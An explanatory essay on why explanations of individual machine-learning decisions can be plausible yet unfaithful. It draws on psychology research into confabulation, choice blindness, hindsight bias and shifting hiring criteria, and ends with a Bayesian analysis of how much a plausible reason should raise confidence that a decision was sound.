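# The pitfalls of explaining individual machine-learning decisions

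## What it means to explain one decision by a machine

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, which patients need attention and who is likely to reoffend. The people affected and the staff who act on the output often want to know the reasons for it. A *per-decision explanation*, also called a local explanation, is an account of why a system gave a particular output in a single case. Software that produces such explanations makes up a large part of the field of explainable AI.

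When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan and the applicant asks why, the bank could answer in three ways. It could send her the model's full list of weights, several pages of decimals. It could tell her "your debt is too high". Or it could show her a table of the model's approval rates for all applicants, broken down by bands of income, debt and so on.

A *trained model* is a mathematical function with numerical settings, called weights, that an algorithm has fitted to past cases. For a loan decision, these cases are old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A *feature* is an input to this function, such as the applicant's income. Real credit models can be fairly simple. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that the American scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The features include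 debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average age of a person's accounts.

Suppose the bank's model works this way, and the bank refuses anyone whose total falls below zero. The applicant opened her accounts recently, which contributes −1.9. Her debt contributes −0.1, her income +0.6, and everything else together +1.0. The total is −0.4, so she gets no loan.

The list of weights is accurate. Someone who knows the method and has the applicant's file could work out the −0.4 from it in an hour, but the applicant probably can't. She understands the sentence about debt at once, but it is false, because the total would still be −0.3 without the debt item. She might spend a year paying off a credit card and be refused again. So an explanation can fail because it is untrue or because the person who receives it can't use it.

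In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set a separate requirement to address each failure. An explanation should be "meaningful", so that its intended audience understands it, and it should have "explanation accuracy", so that it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. They add that the two requirements are in tension, since detail loses some readers and brevity leaves things out. The sentence about debt has a worse fault than brevity, because it gives a reason other than the true one.

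The table is an example of *model-level interpretability*, which means understanding how a model behaves or computes across cases, either because the model is simple enough to read or because someone has studied its parts. Of the three answers, it is the most likely to reveal that the bank approves men more often than women with similar finances. But the applicant can't learn from it which of her own features led to her rejection.

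As Phillips and colleagues point out, the weights in a regression model describe how it treats everyone, and they also explain a single decision once someone plugs in that applicant's values. Nobody can explain a neural network's decision by reading its millions of interacting weights, so the explanation has to come from another method.

### The common forms

Usually it comes from a *post-hoc explanation*, one produced after the decision by a step separate from the one that made it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find some irony in this, because the remedy for a complex model is a second layer of complex method on top. Three forms are common:

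- A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in one output. For the applicant these are the −1.9, the −0.1 and the rest. In an additive model they fall straight out of the arithmetic, while for anything more complicated software has to estimate them, and different methods can give different numbers.
- A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change: "had your accounts been three years old on average, we would have approved the loan".
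- A written reason is an explanation in ordinary language, like the sentence about debt. A clerk, a fixed template or a language model might have produced it.

The form of an explanation matters a good deal to the person reading it. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives scores for the hundred most important features, although an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

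### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The bank might defend its sentence by pointing out that people with heavy debts default more often. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to refuse loans, but the applicant still wouldn't know what led to the decision on her application. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, uses a definition from Biran and Cotton: a justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and need not describe the process that led to it. An *after-the-fact justification* is a reason someone offers in defense of a decision already made, whether or not that reason caused the decision.

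Even a truthful bank can't entirely avoid a related confusion. Martens and colleagues observe that why the system denied someone credit is a different question from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from proxies. Having recently opened accounts doesn't make anyone unable to repay a loan, but it may go along with things that do, so the true explanation of a refusal can sound like a poor reason for it. The applicant may well feel cheated, and a bank that wants satisfied customers has a motive to offer an explanation that sounds better.

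Miller acknowledges that the explainer may want to build trust while the person asking wants to understand, and allows that persuading someone could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues instead that people who ask an AI system for an explanation want to understand the decision process and don't want to be persuaded to accept the decision, even a correct one. The second view looks right for the refused applicant, because she has to act on the answer and persuasion doesn't help her do that.

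One could also accept that explanation tools deliver justifications and ask for better ones. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) do roughly this in *Justifiability and AI*, using the example of a loan applicant called Steve. After the model refuses Steve, the software builds a simpler model that gives the same answer in his case, and takes its reasons from that simpler model. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalization. In the terms of the philosophy of action, an explanation should supply the *motivating reason*, which actually moved the agent, but these tools supply at most a *normative reason*, which would make the act right. Babic and colleagues conclude that institutions should aim openly at justification. If a model is reliable, and its benefits and harms are distributed in an ethically acceptable way, people can trust it without understanding it, much as they trust paracetamol although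 nobody fully understands how it works.

This seems a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a model at all. It is less help to Steve if he suspects that the model relied on something it shouldn't have, because an excellent justification is possible whether or not it did.

### Plausible and faithful

The usual terms for judging explanations come from research on language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other.

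An explanation can be plausible with no guarantee of being faithful. This can happen when a system has an extra component that writes the explanations. Engineers train this component on explanations that people have written, so it learns to produce the kind of text people find sensible, but nothing in its training checks that text against what the model did. A lender's version might cite "employment stability", to borrow an example from Martens and colleagues, when the model doesn't use that factor at all.

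Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the reverse case in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*. A system forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. If the forecast did rest on a representation of an angry god, that explanation is faithful and the system's designer needs it to fix the fault, even though almost anyone would prefer an explanation based on air pressure.

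The thunder god explanation is also easy to understand and fails only on plausibility, whereas the list of loan weights is hard to read. Readability and plausibility are therefore separate properties. A reader who rejects explanations because they sound wrong will reject the ones that reveal a broken model.

How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what people do with it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

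They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases. Nobody has settled how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

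### Who asks, and what they need

An answer that serves one person can be useless to another, even when the decision is the same.

- The person affected wants to know whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time, in the account of Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. Miller adds that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind (why refused, rather than approved?) and expect to hear the one or two causes that made the difference. Miller doubts that lay users can interpret a complete causal chain, however well someone presents it.
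- The professional using the system has to decide whether to act on this output, often quickly. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) takes the case of a clinician who receives a high-risk alert about a patient and has deep medical training but little knowledge of machine learning. For doctors and loan processors alike, *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds the need to understand their own legal liability and to contest an output that looks improper.
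- The developer wants to find faults in the model or its training data. Technical detail is no obstacle here, and a false but soothing reason is worse than none.
- The auditor or regulator asks whether the system meets legal and ethical standards over all its decisions, and wants formal documentation. A single applicant's explanation is weak evidence for that, though it may show where to look.

These needs compete. The obvious design for a hospital serves the clinician, but *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that this can leave out the patient, whom the decision affects most. Laws that require institutions to give reasons don't by themselves settle who the reasons are for. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) draws on interviews in which stakeholders asked for explanations of both single cases and the whole system's biases and limits, and saw value in linking the two.

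### How per-decision methods arose

The demand for explanations is older than the current technology. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component. It worked from explicit rules, so an explanation could point to the rules it had used. Models that learn from data usually can't be explained this way.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wrote in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) that decision trees were then the only common classifiers that explained individual decisions. Other methods ranked features by their usefulness over the whole data set. A few researchers had begun to omit features and record how a single prediction changed. Baehrens and colleagues proposed a procedure that works with any classifier and measures how the predicted probability would change if each feature of a single case changed slightly.

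Their main test shows why explaining individual predictions is useful. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, then explained its predictions for another 4,512. Of ten chemical groups already known to be harmful, nine generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic". One of the nine, the epoxide group, did so in almost every compound that contained it except steroids, where its effect was close to zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic. A ranking of chemical groups across all compounds would have listed epoxides as dangerous and missed this exception. The chemists could check the explanations because they already knew the right answer, which a loan applicant doesn't.

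Seven years later Lipton sorted a much larger set of techniques into those that show how a model works and those that extract information from it afterwards. Lipton valued the second, post-hoc kind because it can be informative and lets people keep an accurate but opaque model. But Lipton cautioned against embracing it blindly, especially where developers tune it to satisfy subjective demands, because they may then, deliberately or not, optimize for "misleading but plausible explanations". One system in the survey had this weakness by design. It used one model to choose moves in a game and a second to describe the first's strategy, which researchers trained to imitate explanations from human players. Those descriptions could sound sensible but need not reflect how the first model chose its moves.

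*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning for models that write out their reasoning about images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary.

Lipton compared machines with people. Journalists and social scientists had found that when colleges and employers attribute their choices to virtues such as leadership or originality, these explanations often mask racial or gender discrimination. The people giving them need not be lying. Lipton wrote that, for all anyone knows, humans may use different processes to make decisions and to explain them. Experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice and often defend the option they rejected, lend this some support.

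## How well people know why they chose

Lipton suggested that people may use one process to decide and another to explain, which was already an old idea in psychology. Experimenters usually test it by setting up a choice so that they know something about its cause that the person choosing may not, and then asking that person for reasons.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known example is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby in a store which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. The pattern was the same in a similar survey of 378 people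 with four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident, after failing to sway people with the smell of the garments. They were unsure of the cause, but suggested that shoppers may hold off on choosing the first things they see.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some of the pairs hinted at an answer. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to bring Tide to mind. On average the hints doubled the share of students who gave the target answer, from 10% to 20%. When the experimenters asked why they had said Tide, students answered that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

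Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned this hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of these people said the twirled weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

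Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, using general beliefs about why people do things, rather than by looking back at what went on in their minds. Their explanations will be correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Most people find it plausible that a mother's habits affect which detergent comes to mind, and implausible that the layout of a table affects a judgment of quality. If this is right, people's reasons will tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

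Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the errors they found are weak evidence of how often people err in ordinary life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's reports. Their experiments also can't show that any particular person was mistaken. If 10% of students say Tide without a hint and 20% say it with one, then about half of the hinted students who said Tide would have said it anyway, and for them the explanation "my mother uses it" may be true.

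*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defense of introspection, argues that skeptics have tested whether people know the causes of a decision process, when they should have tested whether people know the process itself. On this view, a shopper could be well aware of comparing the stockings and settling on a pair without knowing what caused that choice. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a refused loan applicant, who wants to know what caused the refusal.

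*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) recounts how the psychologists' own debate stalled. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed comparing people's reports with the guesses of outsiders who knew only a general description of the situation. If people did no better than the outsiders, they presumably had no inside information. In the late 1980s, the psychologist Peter White objected that nobody knew how access to one's own mind relates to the accuracy of one's reports, and he judged the tests so far inconclusive.

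### Split-brain patients

Researchers needed cases in which they knew why a particular person had done something, and they found a few in neurology. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. After the operation, an experimenter can show a picture to only one half. In a famous case from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, which his left hemisphere had not been shown. He explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. This is *confabulation*, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons.

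*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes how researchers later extrapolated from such patients to everyone else. This was a large step because the operation had cut the connection that would have carried the missing information. As Johansson and colleagues point out, nobody could test for confabulation in healthy people without clear cases of true and false reports to compare.

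### A choice-blindness trial

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to produce such cases with a card trick. A trial with a swap went like this:

1. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces. Behind each photograph is a hidden card that shows the other face.
2. The participant points to the face he or she finds more attractive.
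3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the photograph in front of it with a sleeve. The participant therefore receives the face he or she rejected.
4. The participant picks up the card, and the experimenter immediately asks for the reasons behind the choice.

Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. The analysis excluded two participants who noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it clumsily. The other 118 had three swaps each, for a total of 354.

 

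Participants detected 46 of these swaps, or 13%, at the time, counting any sign of noticing, such as a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly specific questions about whether anything had seemed odd, then described the trick and asked whether participants had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes could pick out the suspicious pictures from their set. A correct pick counted as a detection even if the person also picked pictures that had not been swapped. Including these later detections, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps.

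People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked quite different. Those who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. In an earlier computer version with 18 people, eye-tracking confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, yet they detected only 37% of the swaps. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described such an experiment to participants as a hypothetical. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have noticed.

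Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. Raters who didn't know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Many of the reasons given for swapped faces would have fitted either face. Some were certainly false, as when someone who had picked a blonde said they chose the woman for her dark hair. Others could only refer to the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that she had smiled.

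In the 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues ran the trick on 80 more people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. They compared 163 reports about swapped faces with 228 about real choices, using word counts and a statistical method that measures similarity of meaning. They encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers would reveal more. They again found very few differences between the two sets of reports.

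The 2005 paper raises the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that the case for truthful reports has to be argued. The similarity of the reports doesn't establish this, because a true reason and an invented one can use the same words, and most faces have something nice about them that a person holding the picture can point to. But it does mean that a listener can't tell true reasons from invented ones by how confident or detailed they are.

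### Choices that matter more

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so the participants may have had no real preference. Researchers have therefore tested choices with more at stake. In *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) gave financial choices to 100 people, who detected at most 37.2% of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that personal relevance made no difference among young people.

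McLaughlin and Somerville also found that among people who hadn't detected a swap, 62% of answers were consistent with their initial preferences, while 20% implied a significant change. Someone can miss a swap and still describe their original preference correctly, so the share of people who miss swaps overstates how often people invent reasons.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the trick to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One group rated general principles. The other rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

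The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued to it. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, exposing reversed versions of some statements. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the person's rating had not changed. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had intended.

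Participants corrected, or later claimed to have noticed, 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. Most who noticed assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and three independent raters judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People were more likely to correct a reversal when their rating was extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals where they had marked 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active participants caught more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles, which suggests that involvement with a particular question helps people notice a reversal.

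Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people who argued for the reversed view had no real opinion, because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. I'd add that these people had decent evidence that they held the reversed opinion, since the experimenter read it back to them from their own answer sheet.

 

### Noticing without objecting

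All of these counts depend on participants reporting what they notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether participants notice more than they report. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then showed the rejected photograph in place of the chosen one. Participants looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the manipulation, they looked through all the pairs and identified 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms.

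Ten participants never objected during the experiment, yet they later identified 6.7 of their 8 swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the pictures anyway. Pupil dilation is a common sign of surprise, and participants' pupils dilated more on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap.

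This is a serious challenge to the older studies. A person who knows that the picture is wrong but politely explains it anyway is making up a reason, but isn't confabulating, because the explanation isn't sincere. The setting differed from the card trick, though, in that there was no sleight of hand, people had longer to look, and eight swaps gave them more chances to become suspicious. Some may also have worked out the swaps afterwards, by remembering both what they liked and what they had explained. But the 2005 count could have missed people who would have recognized the swaps, because Johansson and colleagues let people sort through the pictures only if they first said that they had noticed something.

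Reluctance to contradict an experimenter also partly explains why people don't report swaps. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) interrupted a computer version of the face task with a fake Windows error, which an actor playing a researcher fixed either confidently or while admitting a lack of skill. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had met the incompetent researcher chose the button "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a control group that saw no error.

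The effect faded by the last swap. Two further experiments, with 41 students and 442 people online, showed the same pattern, but only on the first swap. In both, participants who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that hadn't happened. They may have become more willing to blame the experimenter as well as better at noticing swaps. Even when the researchers seemed incompetent, participants didn't report most swaps.

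The way an interviewer asks can matter more than any of this. Marchant and colleagues cite an experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) in which participants detected 33% of swaps under ordinary questioning and 80% after an interview that guided them to recall how they had chosen. Most participants evidently still had the information, but a quick "why did you pick this one?", which is how people usually ask for reasons, wasn't enough to bring it out.

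### Annotators who judge AI responses

Companies train language models partly on the judgments of paid annotators, who read two responses and select the better one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether 50 people doing this task online would notice when their choices were swapped. Each person compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the response the person had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none.

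In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the participant chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant praised this other response as specific and accurate.

Some participants who reported no swap gave reasons that traced to the response they had originally chosen, not the one on the screen. Wu treats this as implicit memory of the choice, but they may also have written from memory and barely looked at the screen. Either way, they may still have accurately explained their choice even though they missed the swap.

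The 9% includes only cases where participants explicitly said that the response on display wasn't the one they had selected. Criticizing the response didn't qualify. About 40% of participants showed some form of awareness, and nine people described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected to any swap. The workers needed an approval rating of at least 95% to take part, so they may have had a reason not to complain. Their preferences were probably also weak, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

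### What survives the objections

Researchers had replicated the basic result across a variety of domains by 2014, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), and later work lists versions with touch, sound, taste and smell. There doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis of these experiments. An average would be hard to interpret, since people reported 9% of swaps in one experiment and 56% in another, and the experiments differed in both the task and the definition of noticing.

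Taya and colleagues also mention that after a swap, people often come to like the option they were wrongly given. A false explanation of their original choice may then become a fair description of what they now prefer.

There is also direct evidence that people can know their reasons. Adam Morris and colleagues studied choices between options that differed in several features. They estimated from each person's choices how much weight each feature carried, compared this with the person's own report, and found the reports fairly accurate. This can fit Nisbett and Wilson's own theory, because the features are noticeable and plausible causes of a choice, but it doesn't fit the stronger claim that people never have access to their reasons.

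The evidence supports only the claim that people sometimes give false reasons sincerely and can't tell by introspection that the reasons are false. The shoppers denied that position had affected their choice, even when the interviewers suggested it. Some participants in the card trick gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected, and they did so no less confidently than usual. Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory.

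Suppose a loan officer refuses an application and says the debt was too high. She may well be right, since debt is the sort of cause people notice and report correctly. But she would probably give the same reason, and could believe it just as firmly, if she had refused because she disliked the applicant's manner.

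## Why people can justify opposite outcomes, and what a plausible reason proves

A loan officer could justify refusing an application by pointing to the applicant's debt, or justify approving the same application by pointing to the applicant's income. If one file contains a good reason for either decision, a listener learns little from hearing one of those reasons. Psychologists have tested how easily people produce such reasons by giving different groups opposite answers to the same question, or opposite endings to the same story, and asking each group to make sense of what it received.

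### Explaining an assigned answer

Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason did this in 1976 with Wason's selection task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The question is which cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with an A has a 4 on its back. The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 can break the rule. Most people get this wrong.

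Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and they were generally very confident in those reasons. At most one of the solutions could be right, so the people who defended the others must have reasoned badly somewhere, and their confidence did not reveal the error. The result shows that people can argue sincerely for a wrong answer. Evans and Wason also took it as support for their theory that people's accounts of their own reasoning are essentially rationalizations, but it is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because people who receive an answer from an experimenter have no reasoning of their own to report.

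Most decisions don't have an answer that anyone can prove. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a paper first published in 1975, used real events that students were unlikely to know about. One 150-word passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas were few but brave, and the terrain suited their raids. The British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group read only the passage. Four other groups read an extra sentence that gave the outcome, and each of these groups got a different outcome. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, going by the passage. These were the average estimates in one run, with 20 students in each group:

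| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons that Fischhoff made, using four different events, students rated an outcome as more probable when they thought it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The outcome could still seem unlikely to them. Students who read that the Gurkas had won gave that result only a 38% chance.

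The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who thought the British had won gave the officers' hard-won caution an average rating of 5.8, while those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. Every group read the same facts, but the outcome students believed had happened affected which facts they saw as reasons.

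Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, students had to guess how people who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome gave more reasons for their guesses than those who hadn't. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened may help people decide where to look for reasons and which ones to accept.

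Revising a judgment after learning the outcome can be sensible. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who has seen four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkas won. After another Gurka victory, that person should put the Gurkas' chances above 50%. This might excuse the students, who had no reason to doubt what they read. But it doesn't make their accounts of the war reliable, because three of the four groups were explaining an outcome that never happened.

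Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large effect, but the attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. The effect may be smaller or less dependable than it appeared in the original experiment.

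Fischhoff's students mostly rated facts that someone else had selected. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, had people write the explanation themselves. They gave Stanford students the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not, including each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. For half of the students, the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. The 60 students in the first experiment had to write a page explaining the relationship they had found between risk preference and success.

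Students found both versions easy to explain. Those who had seen the risk-taker succeed often described him braving danger to save people from a burning building while his timid colleague stood by. Those who had seen the cautious man succeed described him weighing the risks before acting decisively, while his reckless colleague rushed in and endangered everyone.

The experimenters then told most of the students that the files were fictitious and that other students had received files showing the opposite. They asked for the students' own views about real firefighters. In a second experiment with 60 more students, those who had explained why risk-takers succeed estimated that successful firefighters would choose the risky option 39 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Those who had explained the reverse estimated 35 points less often. Both groups knew when they made these estimates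 that their only evidence had been two invented cases.

Some students in the second experiment saw the files and learned that they were fictitious without writing an explanation. They also kept opposite beliefs, but the gap between the two groups was 54 points, compared with 74 among students who had written one. This difference wasn't statistically significant on this measure alone, but it was when Anderson and colleagues combined the measure with two others. One student who had seen the risk-taker succeed warned the experimenters that their study wouldn't work because nobody could be persuaded that the true relationship was negative, though half of the participants had received files showing a negative relationship.

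Anderson and colleagues don't claim that every student was irrational. Writing the explanation might have drawn someone's attention to a real advantage of boldness, which would still be real after the two files were discredited. But the same procedure moved people's beliefs in opposite directions, so they couldn't all have moved closer to the truth. Anderson and colleagues suggest also asking people to explain the opposite result, though they didn't test whether this would help.

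### Criteria that follow the choice

In these experiments, someone else supplied the outcome, as the experimenters did in the choice-blindness trials. An employer, by contrast, makes the choice and also gets to say what it depended on. Suppose one candidate has more education and another has more experience. An employer who prefers the first can say that the job calls for education. If the candidates' qualifications had been swapped, the same employer could have said that the job calls for experience, and either reason would sound plausible on its own.

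In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six studies of this in hiring and college admissions. Participants whose decisions were biased by gender or race justified them by inflating the value of whichever qualifications gave their preferred candidate an advantage. They sometimes favored their own group and sometimes another. "Casuistry" means specious reasoning, and Norton and colleagues argue that it makes people look unbiased to themselves and others.

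*Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, summarizes similar experiments that Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published in 2005. Evaluators considered men and women for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. A candidate's gender affected how important evaluators thought the candidate's traits were for the job, and the shift favored men. Gender made no difference to how they saw the traits themselves. If they had simply been applying stereotypes, they should have seen the male candidates as tougher, say, or the female candidates as better communicators. The evaluators who shifted their criteria also believed themselves to be more objective.

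The 2005 experiments alone don't establish how large the bias is, or even that it generally favors men. Tierney and colleagues, a group that includes Uhlmann, treat motivated discrimination as one of four competing theories about such judgments. The other three are that evaluators rely on ordinary expectations about men and women, favor women out of liberal conviction, or guess what the study is about. The experiments do illustrate how a preference could stay hidden from someone who looks at only one decision. The researchers could see the criteria shift only because they compared evaluators who had judged men with those who had judged women.

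Shifting standards can come from prior beliefs rather than wishful thinking. Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed a large study by Charles Ebersole in which people assessed research on whether home care or day care is better for children. People tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Some participants thought home care was better but used day care or planned to, so their hopes conflicted with their beliefs. In an earlier experiment, such people's judgments had followed their hopes, but in Ebersole's data they followed their beliefs. It can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts what you have good grounds to believe.

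Some of Ebersole's participants had to say which research method was more valid before they saw any results. In this group, prior beliefs no longer affected how people judged the studies. An employer could try something similar by writing down what the job requires before opening the applications.

### How much a plausible reason should change a belief

Suppose someone wants to know whether the bank's decision was sound, meaning that it was the right one given the facts and the bank's own standards. The bank gives a plausible reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the effect:

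odds after the reason = odds before × P(plausible reason if sound) ÷ P(plausible reason if unsound)

P stands for probability, and the odds are the probability that the decision was sound divided by the probability that it wasn't. Even odds, 1 to 1, mean a 50% probability that the decision was sound.

Suppose the bank can find a plausible reason for 95% of its sound decisions and 85% of its unsound ones. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, so hearing such a reason should raise a listener's confidence that the decision was sound from 50% to about 53%. If the bank could find a plausible reason for only 10% of its unsound decisions, the ratio would be 9.5, and the same reason should raise confidence from 50% to about 90%.

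These probabilities are invented, and none of the experiments measured them. But the experiments suggest that the chance of finding a plausible reason for an unsound decision is often high. A listener can roughly estimate this chance by trying to justify the opposite decision from the same file. If approval would have been as easy to defend as refusal, plausible reasons were available for both, and at least one of the two decisions was unsound. So a plausible reason is evidence for a decision only to the extent that the opposite decision would have been hard to justify. Joyce Zhou and Thorsten Joachims have studied this problem using predictions of whether defendants will reoffend.

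Giving several reasons doesn't help much. Three independent reasons, each with a ratio of 1.12, would together raise confidence from 50% to only 58%. In practice they would raise it less, because someone who can find one reason in a file can usually find two more.

Failing to find a plausible reason can be more informative than finding one. In the first set of numbers, the bank finds no plausible reason for 5% of its sound decisions and 15% of its unsound ones. When it finds none, confidence that the decision is sound should fall from 50% to 25%. Requiring reasons can therefore catch some bad decisions even when the reasons given prove very little.

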